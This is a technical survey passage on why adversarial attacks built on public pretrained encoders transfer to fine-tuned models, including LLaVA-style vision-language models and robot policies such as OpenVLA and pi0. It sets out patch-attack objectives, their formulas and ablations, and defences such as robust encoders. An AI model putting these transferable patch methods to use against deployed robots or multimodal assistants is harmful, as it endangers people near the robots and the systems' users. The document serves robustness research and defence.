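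The head can cancel the displacement too. The simplest head computes a weighted sum $w \cdot E(x)$, so its output changes by $w \cdot d_v$, which is zero if the displacement is at right angles to $w$. These invented values show both effects:

| Encoder | Displacement | Change in output, head with weights (0.6, 0.8) | Change in output, head with weights (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | (3.0, 4.0) | 5.0 | 0 |
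| Lightly tuned | (2.5, 4.0) | 4.7 | −0.4 |
| Fully tuned | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Real heads can be unaffected by changes in most directions of the encoder's output. A linear classification head with ten classes responds to at most nine directions, because only the differences between its ten scores matter. If the encoder's output has 768 dimensions, a shift in a random direction has only about 11% of its length in those nine. An attacker who doesn't know the head therefore does best to shift the encoder's output as far as possible.

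This may help explain why the image jailbreaks of Schaeffer and colleagues did not transfer even between models that shared a vision encoder. Each image only had to shift the encoder's output in directions that affected one model's projector and language model, and another model's projector could easily suppress that shift.

Fine-tuning also makes a good $\delta$ harder to find, because the attacker follows the gradient of the public encoder and not the victim's. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, work out the error layer by layer. Let $J_i$ describe how the output of layer $i$ responds to its input in the public encoder, and let $H_i$ be the change that fine-tuning makes to that response. By the chain rule, the two gradients differ by an amount proportional to

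$$\prod_{i=1}^{m} (J_i + H_i) - \prod_{i=1}^{m} J_i$$

If the size of each $H_i$ is at most a fraction $r$ of the size of its $J_i$, this difference is at most $(1 + r)^m - 1$ times the product of the sizes of the $J_i$. For 12 layers, the bound is 13% of that product when $r$ is 1%, and 214% when $r$ is 10%. Modest changes in each layer could therefore accumulate quickly, though the actual difference may be smaller than the bound because changes in different layers can partly cancel.

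### Whether the weakness comes from the pretrained weights

A fine-tuned model and its ancestor could have the same weakness without one having passed it to the other. Both might have learned it from similar images. To separate these possibilities, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, compared networks of the same design that learned the same task from different starting points. One started from random weights. The others started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and the researchers tuned either the final layer alone or the whole network. The table gives accuracy in per cent on unaltered images, then under a weak white-box attack:

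| Starting point and tuning | Pet breeds | CIFAR-10 | Noisy images of letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 60.6, then 40.2 | 95.4, then 57.3 | 100.0, then 99.9 |
| Pretrained, final layer tuned | 86.5, then 3.4 | 78.5, then 0.0 | 59.6, then 0.0 |
| Pretrained, whole network tuned | 89.8, then 15.7 | 95.5, then 1.3 | 99.9, then 2.9 |

The contrast was most striking for the letters. The attack almost never fooled a network trained on them from scratch, but it almost always fooled one that started from ImageNet weights, even though both were equally accurate on clean images.

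On photographs, however, much of the gap comes from the weakness of the attack. Under the stronger AutoAttack, the network trained from scratch kept only 5.6% accuracy on pet breeds, compared with 1.0% for the fully tuned one. On flowers, the network trained from scratch did worse, with 3.5% compared with about 11%. On letters, it still kept 99.7%, while the fully tuned network fell to 0%. Pretraining clearly introduced a weakness on letters, but the photograph results alone would not show that it makes models much less robust.

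Zhang and colleagues found evidence that fine-tuned networks inherit weaknesses from the pretrained network. They built a universal perturbation on the pretrained network and applied it to networks fine-tuned from it and to networks trained from scratch. It lowered the fine-tuned networks' accuracy considerably and had little effect on the others. Since both groups had learned the same tasks from the same images, the difference must come from the pretrained weights. In a related test on letters, a universal perturbation built on a fully fine-tuned network also worked on an early version of that network, from when fine-tuning had barely begun, so the weakness was there before the network had learned much about letters.

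This is good evidence of causation, but universal perturbations built on the networks trained from scratch were also weaker, so those networks may resist such patterns in general. A better comparison would be an equally fragile network fine-tuned from a different pretrained network with unrelated weights.

### Attacks that use only the public encoder

If models built on a pretrained encoder inherit its weaknesses, an attacker should be able to fool them without knowing their tasks. Xia and colleagues tested this with the Segment Anything model (SAM), a public model that outlines objects in photographs. Other developers had adapted SAM to outline shadows, camouflaged animals, and organs in CT scans. Each time, they added LoRA matrices or adapters to the image encoder and retrained the part that draws the outlines.

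A standard attack pushed the public encoder's output away from its original value. On images of camouflaged animals, it lowered a similarity score between the predicted and true outlines from 0.88 to 0.37. It worked less well on CT scans, where the overlap between predicted and true organs (100 for a perfect match) fell from 81.9 to 40.8.

Xia and colleagues then improved the attack by starting the search from a pattern that disturbs SAM on most images, and by adding noise to the gradients to imitate the unknown effects of fine-tuning. On CT scans, the starting pattern alone reduced the overlap only to 37.5, the noise alone reduced it to 6.3, and both together reduced it to 5.2. Neither change made much difference on camouflaged animals. The model fine-tuned on CT scans still had the weakness, but the public encoder's gradient was a poor guide to it. CT scans are much less like SAM's training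 images than photos of animals are, so the fine-tuned encoder probably responds to them quite differently from the original.

*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) still describes the transfer of such encoder attacks to downstream models as "barely verified". For SAM this may be fair, but there is broader evidence from image classifiers. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, started with vision transformers pretrained in three ways and adapted them to ten classification datasets. Their attack makes the internal vectors of an altered image as unlike the original ones as possible, at whichever layers of the public encoder prove easiest to disturb. The table gives the victims' error rates under this attack, in per cent:

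| How the encoder was tuned | Three encoders, ten datasets | DINO encoder, ten datasets | DINO encoder, house numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 93.1 | 88.1 | 37.1 |
| LoRA | 95.2 | 94.3 | 78.0 |
| Adapters | 95.3 | 95.9 | 90.3 |

DINO is the predecessor of one of the two encoders in OpenVLA. The error rates include mistakes that the models would make on unaltered images, and random guessing gives 90% errors on ten-class datasets such as house numbers. The average error rates are therefore close to the maximum, which hides most of the effect of fine-tuning. The effect is clearer on house numbers, which look little like the pretraining photographs. Full fine-tuning protected the model far more than LoRA or adapters did, as the formula for $d_v$ would suggest.

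A model fine-tuned from a pretrained encoder may still be vulnerable even if one attack on that encoder fails against it. An older attack by other researchers uses one fixed pattern to disturb the encoder's early layers. It caused a 95% error rate in fully fine-tuned models built on one encoder, but 23% in those built on DINO. Zheng and colleagues found that DINO was most vulnerable in its middle layers, so the older attack had targeted the wrong layers.

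The same method also damaged models that perform quite different tasks. A segmentation model's overlap score fell from 48.1 to 15.5, and an object detector's precision score fell from 51.5 to 35.6. Both models had started from the same kind of pretrained encoder. The detector's score may have fallen less because its head suppressed more of the displacement, but the researchers altered only one corner region of the detector's images, so this comparison isn't enough to tell.

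### What an attacker gains from knowing more

An attacker who knows the backbone may also know something about how the developer adapted it. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this knowledge helps the attack. They took 21 public backbones, all pretrained without labels, and adapted them to four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, pets and flowers). They fine-tuned in four ways, adding either one or three final layers and training either the whole network or only the new layers. This gave 352 models. They attacked each one with surrogates from the same backbone, for about 20,000 comparisons in all.

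A surrogate could differ from its victim in three ways, and the researchers ranked these by how far each reduced the attack's success compared with a white-box attack:

1. Not knowing whether the developer had tuned the whole network or only the final layers cost the attacker most.
2. Not knowing the fine-tuning dataset cost less.
3. Not knowing how many final layers the developer had added hardly mattered.

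Attacks on victim models with a frozen backbone succeeded almost as often as white-box attacks. Full fine-tuning made surrogates much less effective, and matching the victim's other details then helped very little.

The ranking may reflect differences between the victims more than the attacker's knowledge. Arakelyan and colleagues also found that how uncertain the victims' answers became under attack depended strongly on whether the victim was fully tuned, but not detectably on whether the surrogate was. This is consistent with inheritance, which predicts that the outcome depends mainly on how far the victim has moved from the public weights.

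The researchers then attacked the public backbone directly, without surrogates, by lowering the cosine similarity between its representations of the original and altered images. The attack used no labels, task head or information about fine-tuning, yet it did better than almost all the surrogates and was nearly as successful as white-box attacks. On average, it also shifted the victims' output probabilities more than white-box attacks did. This is probably because a surrogate's head steers the attack towards displacements of the representation that matter for that particular head, whereas attacking the backbone makes the whole displacement large.

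Three details make the results look stronger than they are:

- The backbone attack also beat a black-box method that queries the victim, but that method had only 10 queries per image. Arakelyan and colleagues themselves put the usual budget at between 1,000 and 100,000.
- Their success rate counts every wrong answer, including those that the victim would have given without an attack. Averaged over surrogates and victims, it ranged from 48% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and from 25% to 50% on flowers, depending on the backbone.
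- They conclude that knowing the backbone's weights is worth as much as knowing everything else about the victim. But they tested this with surrogates and victims that both came from one backbone, so the attacker with "everything else" also benefited from it. The test shows that knowing the recipe adds little once the attacker has the backbone.

### Separating weights, architecture and pretraining data

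Models with a common backbone share their architecture, pretraining data and starting weights. The study of deepfake detectors by Mamede and colleagues comes closest to separating these factors. Its 60 detectors cover every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated faces. The researchers fine-tuned every detector in full, so any effect of pretraining had to persist through that training.

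To estimate the effect of sharing one property, they held the other properties of the surrogate and the victim fixed. The table gives the average increase in attack success, in percentage points:

| What surrogate and victim share | AutoAttack | Attack optimised to survive rotations, shifts and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Fine-tuning data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
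| Broad type only (both convolutional or both transformers) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight increases were statistically significant, but their ranking depends on the attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that models with a shared architecture have similar sensitivities to small changes, while models trained on shared data learn overlapping features even when their architectures differ. They suggest that each attack exploits one of these similarities more than the other. They did not measure gradients or representations, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

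Neither the architecture row nor the pretraining row isolates the effect of shared starting weights, because two detectors started from the same weights only if they had both the same architecture and the same pretraining. The pretraining estimate averages 870 matched comparisons. In 750 of them, the surrogate and victim had different architectures, so they could not have started from the same weights. Even if shared starting weights had raised attack success by 100 points in each of the other 120, the average would have risen by only 13.8 points.

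With the attack optimised to survive rotations, shifts and noise, the increase was 21.3 points. This is above the ceiling, so inherited weights cannot explain all of it. Similar pretraining must also have helped attacks transfer between networks with unrelated weights, as the non-robust feature account predicts. With AutoAttack, the increase was 9.4 points, which is below the ceiling, so inherited weights could in principle explain all of it.

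The architecture estimate has the opposite problem, because in 40 of its 90 comparisons the detectors with the same architecture also had the same pretraining and hence the same starting weights. In the other 50, they shared only the architecture. Showing how much the shared weights add would require reporting the two groups separately. Other researchers could do this with the complete results that Mamede and colleagues have released, but the study trained each detector only once, so chance differences between training runs would make the answer less precise.

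### Replacing the encoder with a robust one

If descendants inherit their weakness from the encoder, a more robust encoder should make them less vulnerable. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a public vision transformer that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it for new tasks and attacked the fine-tuned models through the public encoder, as before. Error rates were below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA, compared with more than 90% for descendants of ordinary encoders. LoRA again led to higher error rates than full fine-tuning, by almost 10 percentage points. The robust encoder also had a different architecture, so adversarial training may not account for all of the improvement.

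Developers can instead add protection during fine-tuning, but how well it works depends on the attacks they train against. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary encoder on CIFAR-10 using images altered by their own attack. That model classified 87.8% of images correctly under the attack and 90.5% without it. A model trained against the older fixed-pattern attack classified 97.7% correctly without an attack, but only 26.3% under the new one.

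Vision-language models offer a neater test, because researchers can replace the encoder and leave the rest of the model alone. Many of these models use the image encoder from CLIP. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, fine-tune that encoder with a loss that includes the term

$$\lVert E_0(x) - E_\theta(x + \delta) \rVert^2$$

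where $E_0$ is the original encoder, $E_\theta$ the new one and $\delta$ an adversarial change. This penalises the displacement directly, by training the new encoder to give an attacked image the vector that the original encoder gave the clean one. The new encoder can then replace the old one in LLaVA, an open vision-language model, without any retraining of the language model.

Wang and colleagues add a second term that keeps the attacked image's vector close to that of a correct written description and away from that of the most similar wrong one. They report that LLaVA resists attacks better with their encoder than with earlier robust encoders, both when describing pictures and when answering questions about them. In one example, LLaVA correctly identified a Ferris wheel in an attacked photograph with the new encoder, but answered "Carousel" with one earlier robust encoder and "Bus" with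 another.

The earlier encoders' robustness did not carry over to every task. TeCoA was trained to match attacked images to short class labels, and Wang and colleagues found that its robustness was mostly limited to classification and did not extend well to answering questions. FARE was trained only to keep its output steady under attack. It transferred better to other tasks but was less effective against attacks on the match between images and text. A head can thus be sensitive to shifts in the encoder's output that the encoder's training did not penalise enough.

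*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) compares the captions that LLaVA produces with several robust encoders. In two of its examples, LLaVA gave the same caption with FARE and Sim-CLIP, both adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP, but a different one with the paper's own encoder. In one, the caption described a man with a book when LLaVA used FARE or Sim-CLIP, and a man with a wine glass when it used the paper's encoder. Two examples are weak evidence, but they hint that a model's descriptions depend on its encoder's ancestry, as one would expect if fine-tuned encoders keep much of what their common ancestor learned.

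Results like these are stronger evidence that robust encoders work as a remedy than that inheritance causes transfer. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also puts a robust version of CLIP into LLaVA and builds new adversarial images for every model it evaluates. That is the right way to test a defence, since a real attacker would adapt to it. Testing inheritance would require building the images once, on the original encoder, and trying them on LLaVA before and after its encoder is replaced.

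A robust encoder would be a poor control for testing whether an attack depends on the original encoder's weights, because it resists small changes of every kind. An ordinary encoder trained separately would be more informative. If the attack failed with that encoder too, the original weights must have mattered. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) provides part of this comparison, reporting that ALIGN, which also learned from images with captions but shares no weights with CLIP, still recognises some images altered to fool CLIP. Similar training therefore does not reproduce all of CLIP's weaknesses.

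Models built on a robust public encoder would still share its remaining weaknesses, and attackers could study it as easily as any other public encoder. It might even help them attack unrelated models, since Springer and colleagues found that slightly robust networks make the best surrogates. The benefit to models built on it depends on how much the encoder reduces the displacement and whether their heads respond to what remains.

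## Which parts robot policies share, and what each explanation predicts

Two robot policies may share a pretrained encoder, a set of demonstrations, a way of generating actions, or a robot arm. Any of these could explain why a patch built on one policy also misleads the other, so a transfer test is hard to interpret without knowing which ones they share. The table lists these parts for ten policies. Open X-Embodiment is a pooled collection of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. A video tokenizer is a network that compresses frames into vectors before the main model processes them.

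| Policy | Vision encoder | Language or video backbone | Robot pretraining data | Fine-tuning data | Action head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | DINOv2 and SigLIP | Llama 2 | Open X-Embodiment | LIBERO, one suite per model | Discrete tokens |
| OpenVLA-OFT | As OpenVLA | As OpenVLA | As OpenVLA | LIBERO, one suite or all four | Direct regression, in chunks |
| UniVLA | DINOv2 and SigLIP | Llama 2 | Robot and human videos without action labels | LIBERO, one suite per model | Learned latent actions, then a decoder |
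| CronusVLA (7B version) | DINOv2 and SigLIP | Llama 2 | Open X-Embodiment | LIBERO, one suite per model | Continuous, from several frames |
| $\pi_0$ | SigLIP | Gemma | Developers' own data and Open X-Embodiment | LIBERO | Flow matching |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | SigLIP | Gemma | A broader mixture of robot and web data | LIBERO | Flow matching |
| GR00T N1 | SigLIP 2 | SmolLM2 | Robot, simulated and human data | LIBERO | Flow matching |
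| FastWAM | Wan2.2 video tokenizer | Wan2.2-5B video model | None | LIBERO, all four suites | Flow matching |
| LaWAM | DINOv3 (frozen) and Qwen3-VL's own encoder | First 16 layers of Qwen3-VL | About 3,000 hours of robot video, 1,500 of human video | LIBERO, all four suites | Flow matching |
| Cosmos Policy | Wan2.1 video tokenizer | Cosmos-Predict2-2B video model | None | LIBERO, all four suites | None: the video model generates the actions |

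### Common ancestors behind different names

*VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer across architectures using OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA, chosen because they encode actions so differently. But all three use the same pair of image encoders and the same language model, so a patch that transfers among them may be exploiting only that shared backbone.

OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ have different language models, but both use SigLIP to encode images. SigLIP is one of OpenVLA's two image encoders, and it is also the image encoder in PaliGemma, the vision-language model $\pi_0$ starts from. Transfer between OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ is therefore not a clean test of unrelated backbones, although Lu and colleagues describe the $\pi$ family as fundamentally different from OpenVLA in its choice of backbone.

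Neither policy kept SigLIP frozen. OpenVLA trained the encoder along with the rest of the model because freezing it made the policy worse, and PaliGemma had already trained SigLIP further before work on $\pi_0$ began. Each copy has therefore changed separately from the public encoder, so a patch might not shift their outputs in the same way.

*LaWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps its DINOv3 encoder frozen throughout, so an attacker could compute exactly how a patch shifts the encoder's output. That would not be enough to predict the effect on the robot, because LaWAM also passes the image through Qwen3-VL, which the developers train.

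Parts with similar names or designs may still have different weights. DINOv3 is a newer network than OpenVLA's DINOv2 and has its own weights. LaWAM's action head follows the design of GR00T's, but Chen and colleagues train it from scratch. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) and *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) both use video tokenizers from the Wan project, but the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2 model has a newer tokenizer that compresses images more strongly, so the two policies' tokenizers are related but probably not identical.

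Even policies called "world action models" work in different ways. FastWAM learns to predict video during training but skips the prediction when it controls a robot. LaWAM predicts the image features at the end of the next action chunk, and its action head uses both these and the current features. An adversarial patch can therefore distort both sets of features in LaWAM.

### What changes when the model controls a robot

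A motor command can be wrong by any amount, whereas a classifier's label either flips or stays the same. The task fails only if the error exceeds what the robot can tolerate at that moment. An arm crossing open space can be a centimetre off without consequence, while *Cosmos Policy* reports that millimetres can decide whether a robot manages to open a sealed bag. Failures should therefore cluster where precision matters, and some evidence supports this. When Liu and colleagues put their patch under the second of two objects, the robot had handled the first object successfully in about nine out of ten failed trials.

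The closed loop can shrink an error or enlarge it. Suppose that the patch adds an error $b$ with each new action chunk, and that a fraction $a$ of the existing error remains after the policy next looks at the scene:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + b$$

In an invented example, $b$ = 1 mm, the task takes 20 chunks, and it tolerates 10 mm of error. If the policy corrects half of its error each time ($a$ = 0.5), the error levels off at 2 mm and the task succeeds. Without correction ($a$ = 1), the error reaches 20 mm, and if each error leads to a slightly larger one ($a$ = 1.1), it reaches 57 mm. A patch could therefore disturb two victim policies equally, yet one would nearly always succeed and the other would nearly always fail.

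In a real policy $a$ is not constant, and the patch can affect it because the policy corrects itself using the same camera images. Recovery is more likely if the patch leaves the camera's view or the robot has time for another attempt. It also depends on how often the policy processes new camera images, because each update is a chance for the policy to correct itself but also for the patch to mislead it. In a 520-step trial, Cosmos Policy, which executes chunks of 16 commands, processes new images 33 times, while OpenVLA-OFT, with chunks of eight, does so 65 times.

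Flow matching adds a second loop inside each action chunk. Tae and Lee included the patch in $\pi_0$'s input images during only one early denoising step and used clean images for the rest. The disturbance first shrank, then grew about threefold. OpenVLA generates discrete tokens without a denoising loop, so a patch tuned to exploit that loop could lose much of its strength on OpenVLA even if both policies misperceive the scene in the same way.

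Commands also depend on the robot's body. An attack that makes OpenVLA choose a particular action token has no direct counterpart in a policy without those tokens, which is why Fu and colleagues could not run the earlier token-based attacks on UniVLA. They argue that such attacks overfit to one action head and one robot's range of movements. LIBERO's arm takes seven numbers per command, while ALOHA, a two-armed robot also tested in *Cosmos Policy*, has 14 joints.

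Joint sensors give some policies information that a patch cannot alter. FastWAM, Cosmos Policy and $\pi_0$ receive readings of the arm's position, while Chen and colleagues leave these readings out of LaWAM to stop it from memorising particular trajectories. The readings should help if a patch causes a wrong estimate of where the arm is, but much less if the error is in the position of the bowl, which joint sensors don't measure. Tae and Lee's white-box patch made $\pi_0$ fail almost every time even though they left the joint readings untouched, so the readings don't guarantee safety.

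### Predictions for four kinds of pair

The explanations overlap, and several could be true at once. They still differ in where they predict strong transfer, meaning much more harm than a random patch does:

| Pair of policies | Shared data and similar boundaries | Non-robust features | Similar representations | Inherited backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoint, different fine-tuning | Strong if the fine-tuning data overlap | Strong if the data and objective are similar | Strong, unless fine-tuning changes the representations a lot | Strong, but weaker after heavy fine-tuning |
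| Same backbone, different action head | Strong if the data are the same | Strong if the training objectives are similar | Strong if the patch disturbs the layers before the head | Strong if the patch disturbs the encoder, weak if it exploits one head |
| Different backbones, same robot data | Strong | Strong for similar objectives, weaker for different ones | Depends on how alike the policies' responses are | Weak |
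| Different bodies | Weak, because scenes and movements differ | Strong for features of objects, weak for features of the arm | Depends on how alike the policies' responses are | Strong from the same checkpoint, otherwise weak |

FastWAM and Cosmos Policy are the best pair for telling the explanations apart, because they have different backbones but the same robot data. If a shared backbone is the main cause of transfer, a patch built on FastWAM should harm Cosmos Policy little more than a random patch does. If shared data are the main cause, the patch should harm Cosmos Policy a lot. Both policies learned to control robots only from LIBERO demonstrations, so differences in robot pretraining cannot complicate the comparison.

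Strong transfer between such policies would show that inheritance isn't necessary, although it could still add to the effect. Researchers could test whether it does with a variant that *Cosmos Policy* describes, which learned from the same demonstrations but started from random weights. If a patch built on FastWAM harmed the pretrained and random-start versions equally, but a patch built on a second pretrained copy harmed the pretrained version more, that would be good evidence of inherited weakness. Zhang, Sang and colleagues made a similar comparison with image classifiers.

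Weak transfer between policies that fit the same demonstrations equally well would be evidence against the shared-data explanation. It would not refute the non-robust feature account, because Li and colleagues found that networks with different training objectives learn different non-robust features. Yuan and colleagues trained a version of FastWAM with the same architecture but without the video-prediction objective, which could be used to test the objective's role. If the objective determines which features a policy relies on, patches should transfer less well between this version and the original than between two copies trained the same way. Equal transfer would be evidence against that part of the non-robust feature account.

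If similar representations explain transfer, then across many pairs of policies, attacks should transfer better between policies that respond more similarly to patched images. Similarity on clean images is not enough. If pairs with closely matching responses showed no more transfer than other pairs, that would count against this explanation. The similarity has to be measured in the layers that the patch disturbs, since Gupta and colleagues found that vision-language models can differ just after the projector and agree almost completely by the last layer.

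A change of body usually brings a change of scenes, cameras and data. Cosmos Policy tuned the same video model separately for LIBERO, for ALOHA and for RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks that uses the same type of arm as LIBERO. A patch built on the LIBERO version could therefore be tested on the RoboCasa version, where the scenes are new but the type of arm is the same, and then on the ALOHA version, where both are new. If it harmed the RoboCasa version but not the ALOHA version, the body would be a likely reason, though the difference between a simulation and a real robot could also explain the result. If the patch failed on both, that would be weaker evidence against inheritance than it seems, because each round of tuning updated all the video model's weights.

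These predictions are about how much a patch disturbs the policy, which the success rate measures only indirectly. Experimenters could also replay the same recorded frames to each policy, with and without the patch, and compare the commands. Because the frames are recorded, a policy's earlier commands would not affect its later input. Dividing each change by the policy's normal range of movement would make it easier to compare policies that use different command formats.

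### Nearly every policy learned from LIBERO

These predictions are hard to test mainly because nearly all the tested policies were fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. Each of LIBERO's four suites provides 500 demonstrations, all showing the same simulated arm. Two of the policies that Liu and colleagues tested can therefore have entirely separate backbones and still have learned from the same demonstrations.

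These recordings account for most of what the policies can do on LIBERO. FastWAM, trained on no other robot data, succeeds in 97.6% of trials. Cosmos Policy loses only 3.9 percentage points when it is trained from random weights. When Chen and colleagues skipped the stage that pretrains LaWAM's whole policy on robot data, its score on Long fell only from 97.0% to 96.4%. So a policy can score highly while using little of what its backbone learned elsewhere, and two policies could develop the same weakness from fine-tuning alone.

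A policy can also score well on LIBERO while depending on the benchmark's particular scenes. *Faster-WAM* (Ma et al., 2026) reports that FastWAM scores 51.5% on LIBERO-Plus, the variant with non-adversarial changes. The paper's own policy, also called Faster-WAM, has a much smaller action head and scores 78.3% after training on LIBERO. Policies can evidently learn different things from the same demonstrations, so sharing demonstrations does not guarantee sharing a weakness. Still, if a policy fails this often after ordinary changes, a patch may succeed by disturbing some regularity of LIBERO scenes that many policies have learned.

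Each of Fu and colleagues' 12 victim models was fine-tuned on a single suite, which reduces the overlap but leaves the arm and the simulator the same. Fu and colleagues also used real footage from BridgeData V2 to build patches on a version of OpenVLA that had not been fine-tuned on LIBERO, as did Lu and colleagues. When such a patch works on a LIBERO-trained descendant of OpenVLA, a shared backbone could explain the transfer, but shared LIBERO demonstrations can't. Liu and colleagues' attack transferred from FastWAM to OpenVLA-OFT, which share no known pretrained weights but do share LIBERO, so LIBERO could explain that transfer.

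Separating the two causes also requires pairs of policies that share neither, such as a FastWAM trained only on BridgeData V2 and an OpenVLA-OFT trained only on LIBERO. If a patch still transferred between them, the cause would have to be something more general, such as the visual features that large models learn from ordinary images and video, or the appearance of robot arms.

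## Robot policies with the same backbone

Two studies of closely related policies reached almost opposite results. Lu and colleagues built a patch on OpenVLA that cut the success rate of a descendant, OpenVLA-OFT, from 98.25% to 5.75%. Tae and Lee built patches that made $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ fail at nearly everything, but a patch built on one did far less harm to the other, although both policies started from PaliGemma. A shared backbone is therefore not enough to make a patch transfer. The studies also differ in which part of the policy the patch was built to disturb, which camera sees the patch, how large the patch is, and how closely the surrogate and victim are related.

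### Patches aimed at the action tokens

The first patches for OpenVLA targeted its motor commands directly. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, started from the problem that neighbouring action tokens move the arm by almost the same amount, so making the policy choose a wrong token may change nothing. They designed three objectives that take the resulting movement into account:

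- UADA pushes chosen numbers in the command towards whichever end of their range is further from the correct value.
- UPA turns the hand's direction of movement away from the correct one.
- TMA makes the policy output a chosen value, such as zero.

Because picking a single token gives no useful gradient, UADA works with an average over all 256 bins,

$$\bar{y} = \sum_{b} p_b\, v_b$$

where $p_b$ is the probability that OpenVLA gives to bin $b$ and $v_b$ is the bin's value on a scale up to 1. If the correct value is 0.3, the attack pulls $\bar{y}$ towards 1. The objective thus depends on a set of probabilities that many other policies don't compute.

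The researchers built their patches on the version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO's Long suite and also tested them on the versions fine-tuned for the other suites. When UADA targeted the three numbers that move the hand, every trial failed in all four suites. The failure rate was 23.5% without a patch and 28.3% with a random one. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) later tested seven kinds of patch, all built on the Spatial suite. None left OpenVLA with a success rate above 10% in any suite, so the choice of objective hardly matters when the victim is another OpenVLA.

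It matters much more when the victim produces its commands differently. Lu and colleagues used these older objectives for comparison with their own. The table gives average success rates over the four suites, in per cent, for patches built on OpenVLA after fine-tuning on Long:

| Patch | OpenVLA, one version per suite | OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites | OpenVLA-OFT, one version per suite | $\pi_0$ |
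|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 98.25 | 97.0 | 92.0 |
| UADA, three movement numbers | 0.0 | 41.25 | 61.25 | 91.5 |
| Lu and colleagues' patch | 0.5 | 5.75 | 43.5 | 86.0 |

Both patches disable OpenVLA almost completely, so the differences in the other columns don't come from one patch being stronger on the surrogate. UADA seems to have overfitted to the way OpenVLA turns its internal state into tokens, a step that OpenVLA-OFT replaced with direct regression. The TMA results support this reading, since forcing the forward-movement number to zero made 99.5% of OpenVLA's trials fail, but OpenVLA-OFT trained on all suites still completed 69.25% of its trials. Wang, Han and colleagues described their patches as model-specific.

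The overfitting was only partial, since UADA still reduced the performance of that version of OpenVLA-OFT by 57 percentage points. A patch can change OpenVLA's tokens only by changing what the backbone computes, and OpenVLA-OFT inherited that backbone.

### Aiming at the projector's output

Lu and colleagues wanted a patch that did not depend on the action head at all. Let $z_i$ be the output of the surrogate's vision encoder and projector for image $i$, and $\tilde{z}_i$ the output for the same image with the patch. The core of their objective, averaged over images, is to maximise

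$$\lVert \tilde{z}_i - z_i \rVert_1 \;-\; \lambda \log \frac{\exp(s(z_i, \tilde{z}_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s(z_i, \tilde{z}_j)/\tau)}$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity, and $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are constants. The first term rewards a large shift in the features. The second is large when a patched image resembles its own original less than other patched images do, so it rewards the patch for erasing what distinguishes one scene from another. No motor command appears anywhere in the formula.

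The full method has three more parts. The first adds faint noise that counteracts the patch during optimisation, to imitate the slightly robust surrogates that Springer and colleagues found very effective. The second draws the instruction's attention towards the patch, and the third makes the patch's features conflict with the instruction.

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them in turn. They ran this ablation only with patches built on real-robot data, which transfer less well, and tested them on the separately tuned versions of OpenVLA-OFT:

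| Version of the attack | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 61.5 |
| Without the noise | 62.25 |
| Without the attention part | 62.5 |
| Without the instruction part | 63.5 |
| Without the size term | 64.0 |
| Without the contrastive (second) term | 70.75 |
| Without the whole feature objective | 85.75 |

Without the feature objective, the patch did about as badly as the older action-targeting patches in the same setting, which left success rates between 84.5% and 90.25%. Each of the three extra parts changed the success rate by at most 2 points, less than the standard error of about 2.4 points for 400 trials. Nearly all the advantage therefore comes from attacking the features, especially from the contrastive term, which Lu and colleagues interpret as controlling the direction of the shift. It would be useful to repeat the ablation with patches built in simulation, where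 the transfer was much stronger.

The separately tuned versions completed 43.5% of tasks on average, but the rate varied widely between suites. The surrogate had been fine-tuned on Long, and the version of OpenVLA-OFT tuned on Long completed only 3% of its tasks. The versions tuned on Spatial, Object and Goal completed 66%, 43% and 62%. The version trained on all four suites, including Long, completed at most 10% in any suite. So the patch transferred best to victims trained on the same demonstrations as the surrogate.

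Long tasks are also easier to disrupt because they have more stages, but that can't be the whole explanation. The Long version of OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 3% to 4% of the time under UADA patches built in simulation on the Long version of OpenVLA, and 84% to 90% of the time under patches built on the original OpenVLA with real-robot data. The two sets of data also differed in image style, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared demonstrations. It still suggests that a shared backbone and shared demonstrations together produce much more transfer than a shared backbone alone.

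The lack of a random-patch control matters because covering part of the view can make OpenVLA-OFT fail without any optimisation. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary disturbances, reports success rates of 41.5%, 17.5% and 7.5% for this policy under three levels of occlusion. The weaker comparison patches can partly make up for the missing control. Lu and colleagues placed patches where they would not hide any objects, and OpenVLA-OFT trained on all suites still succeeded 91.25% of the time with the least harmful one. If the patches were the same size, the presence of a patch alone lowered the success rate by at most 7 points, so optimisation must account for most of the fall to 5.75%.

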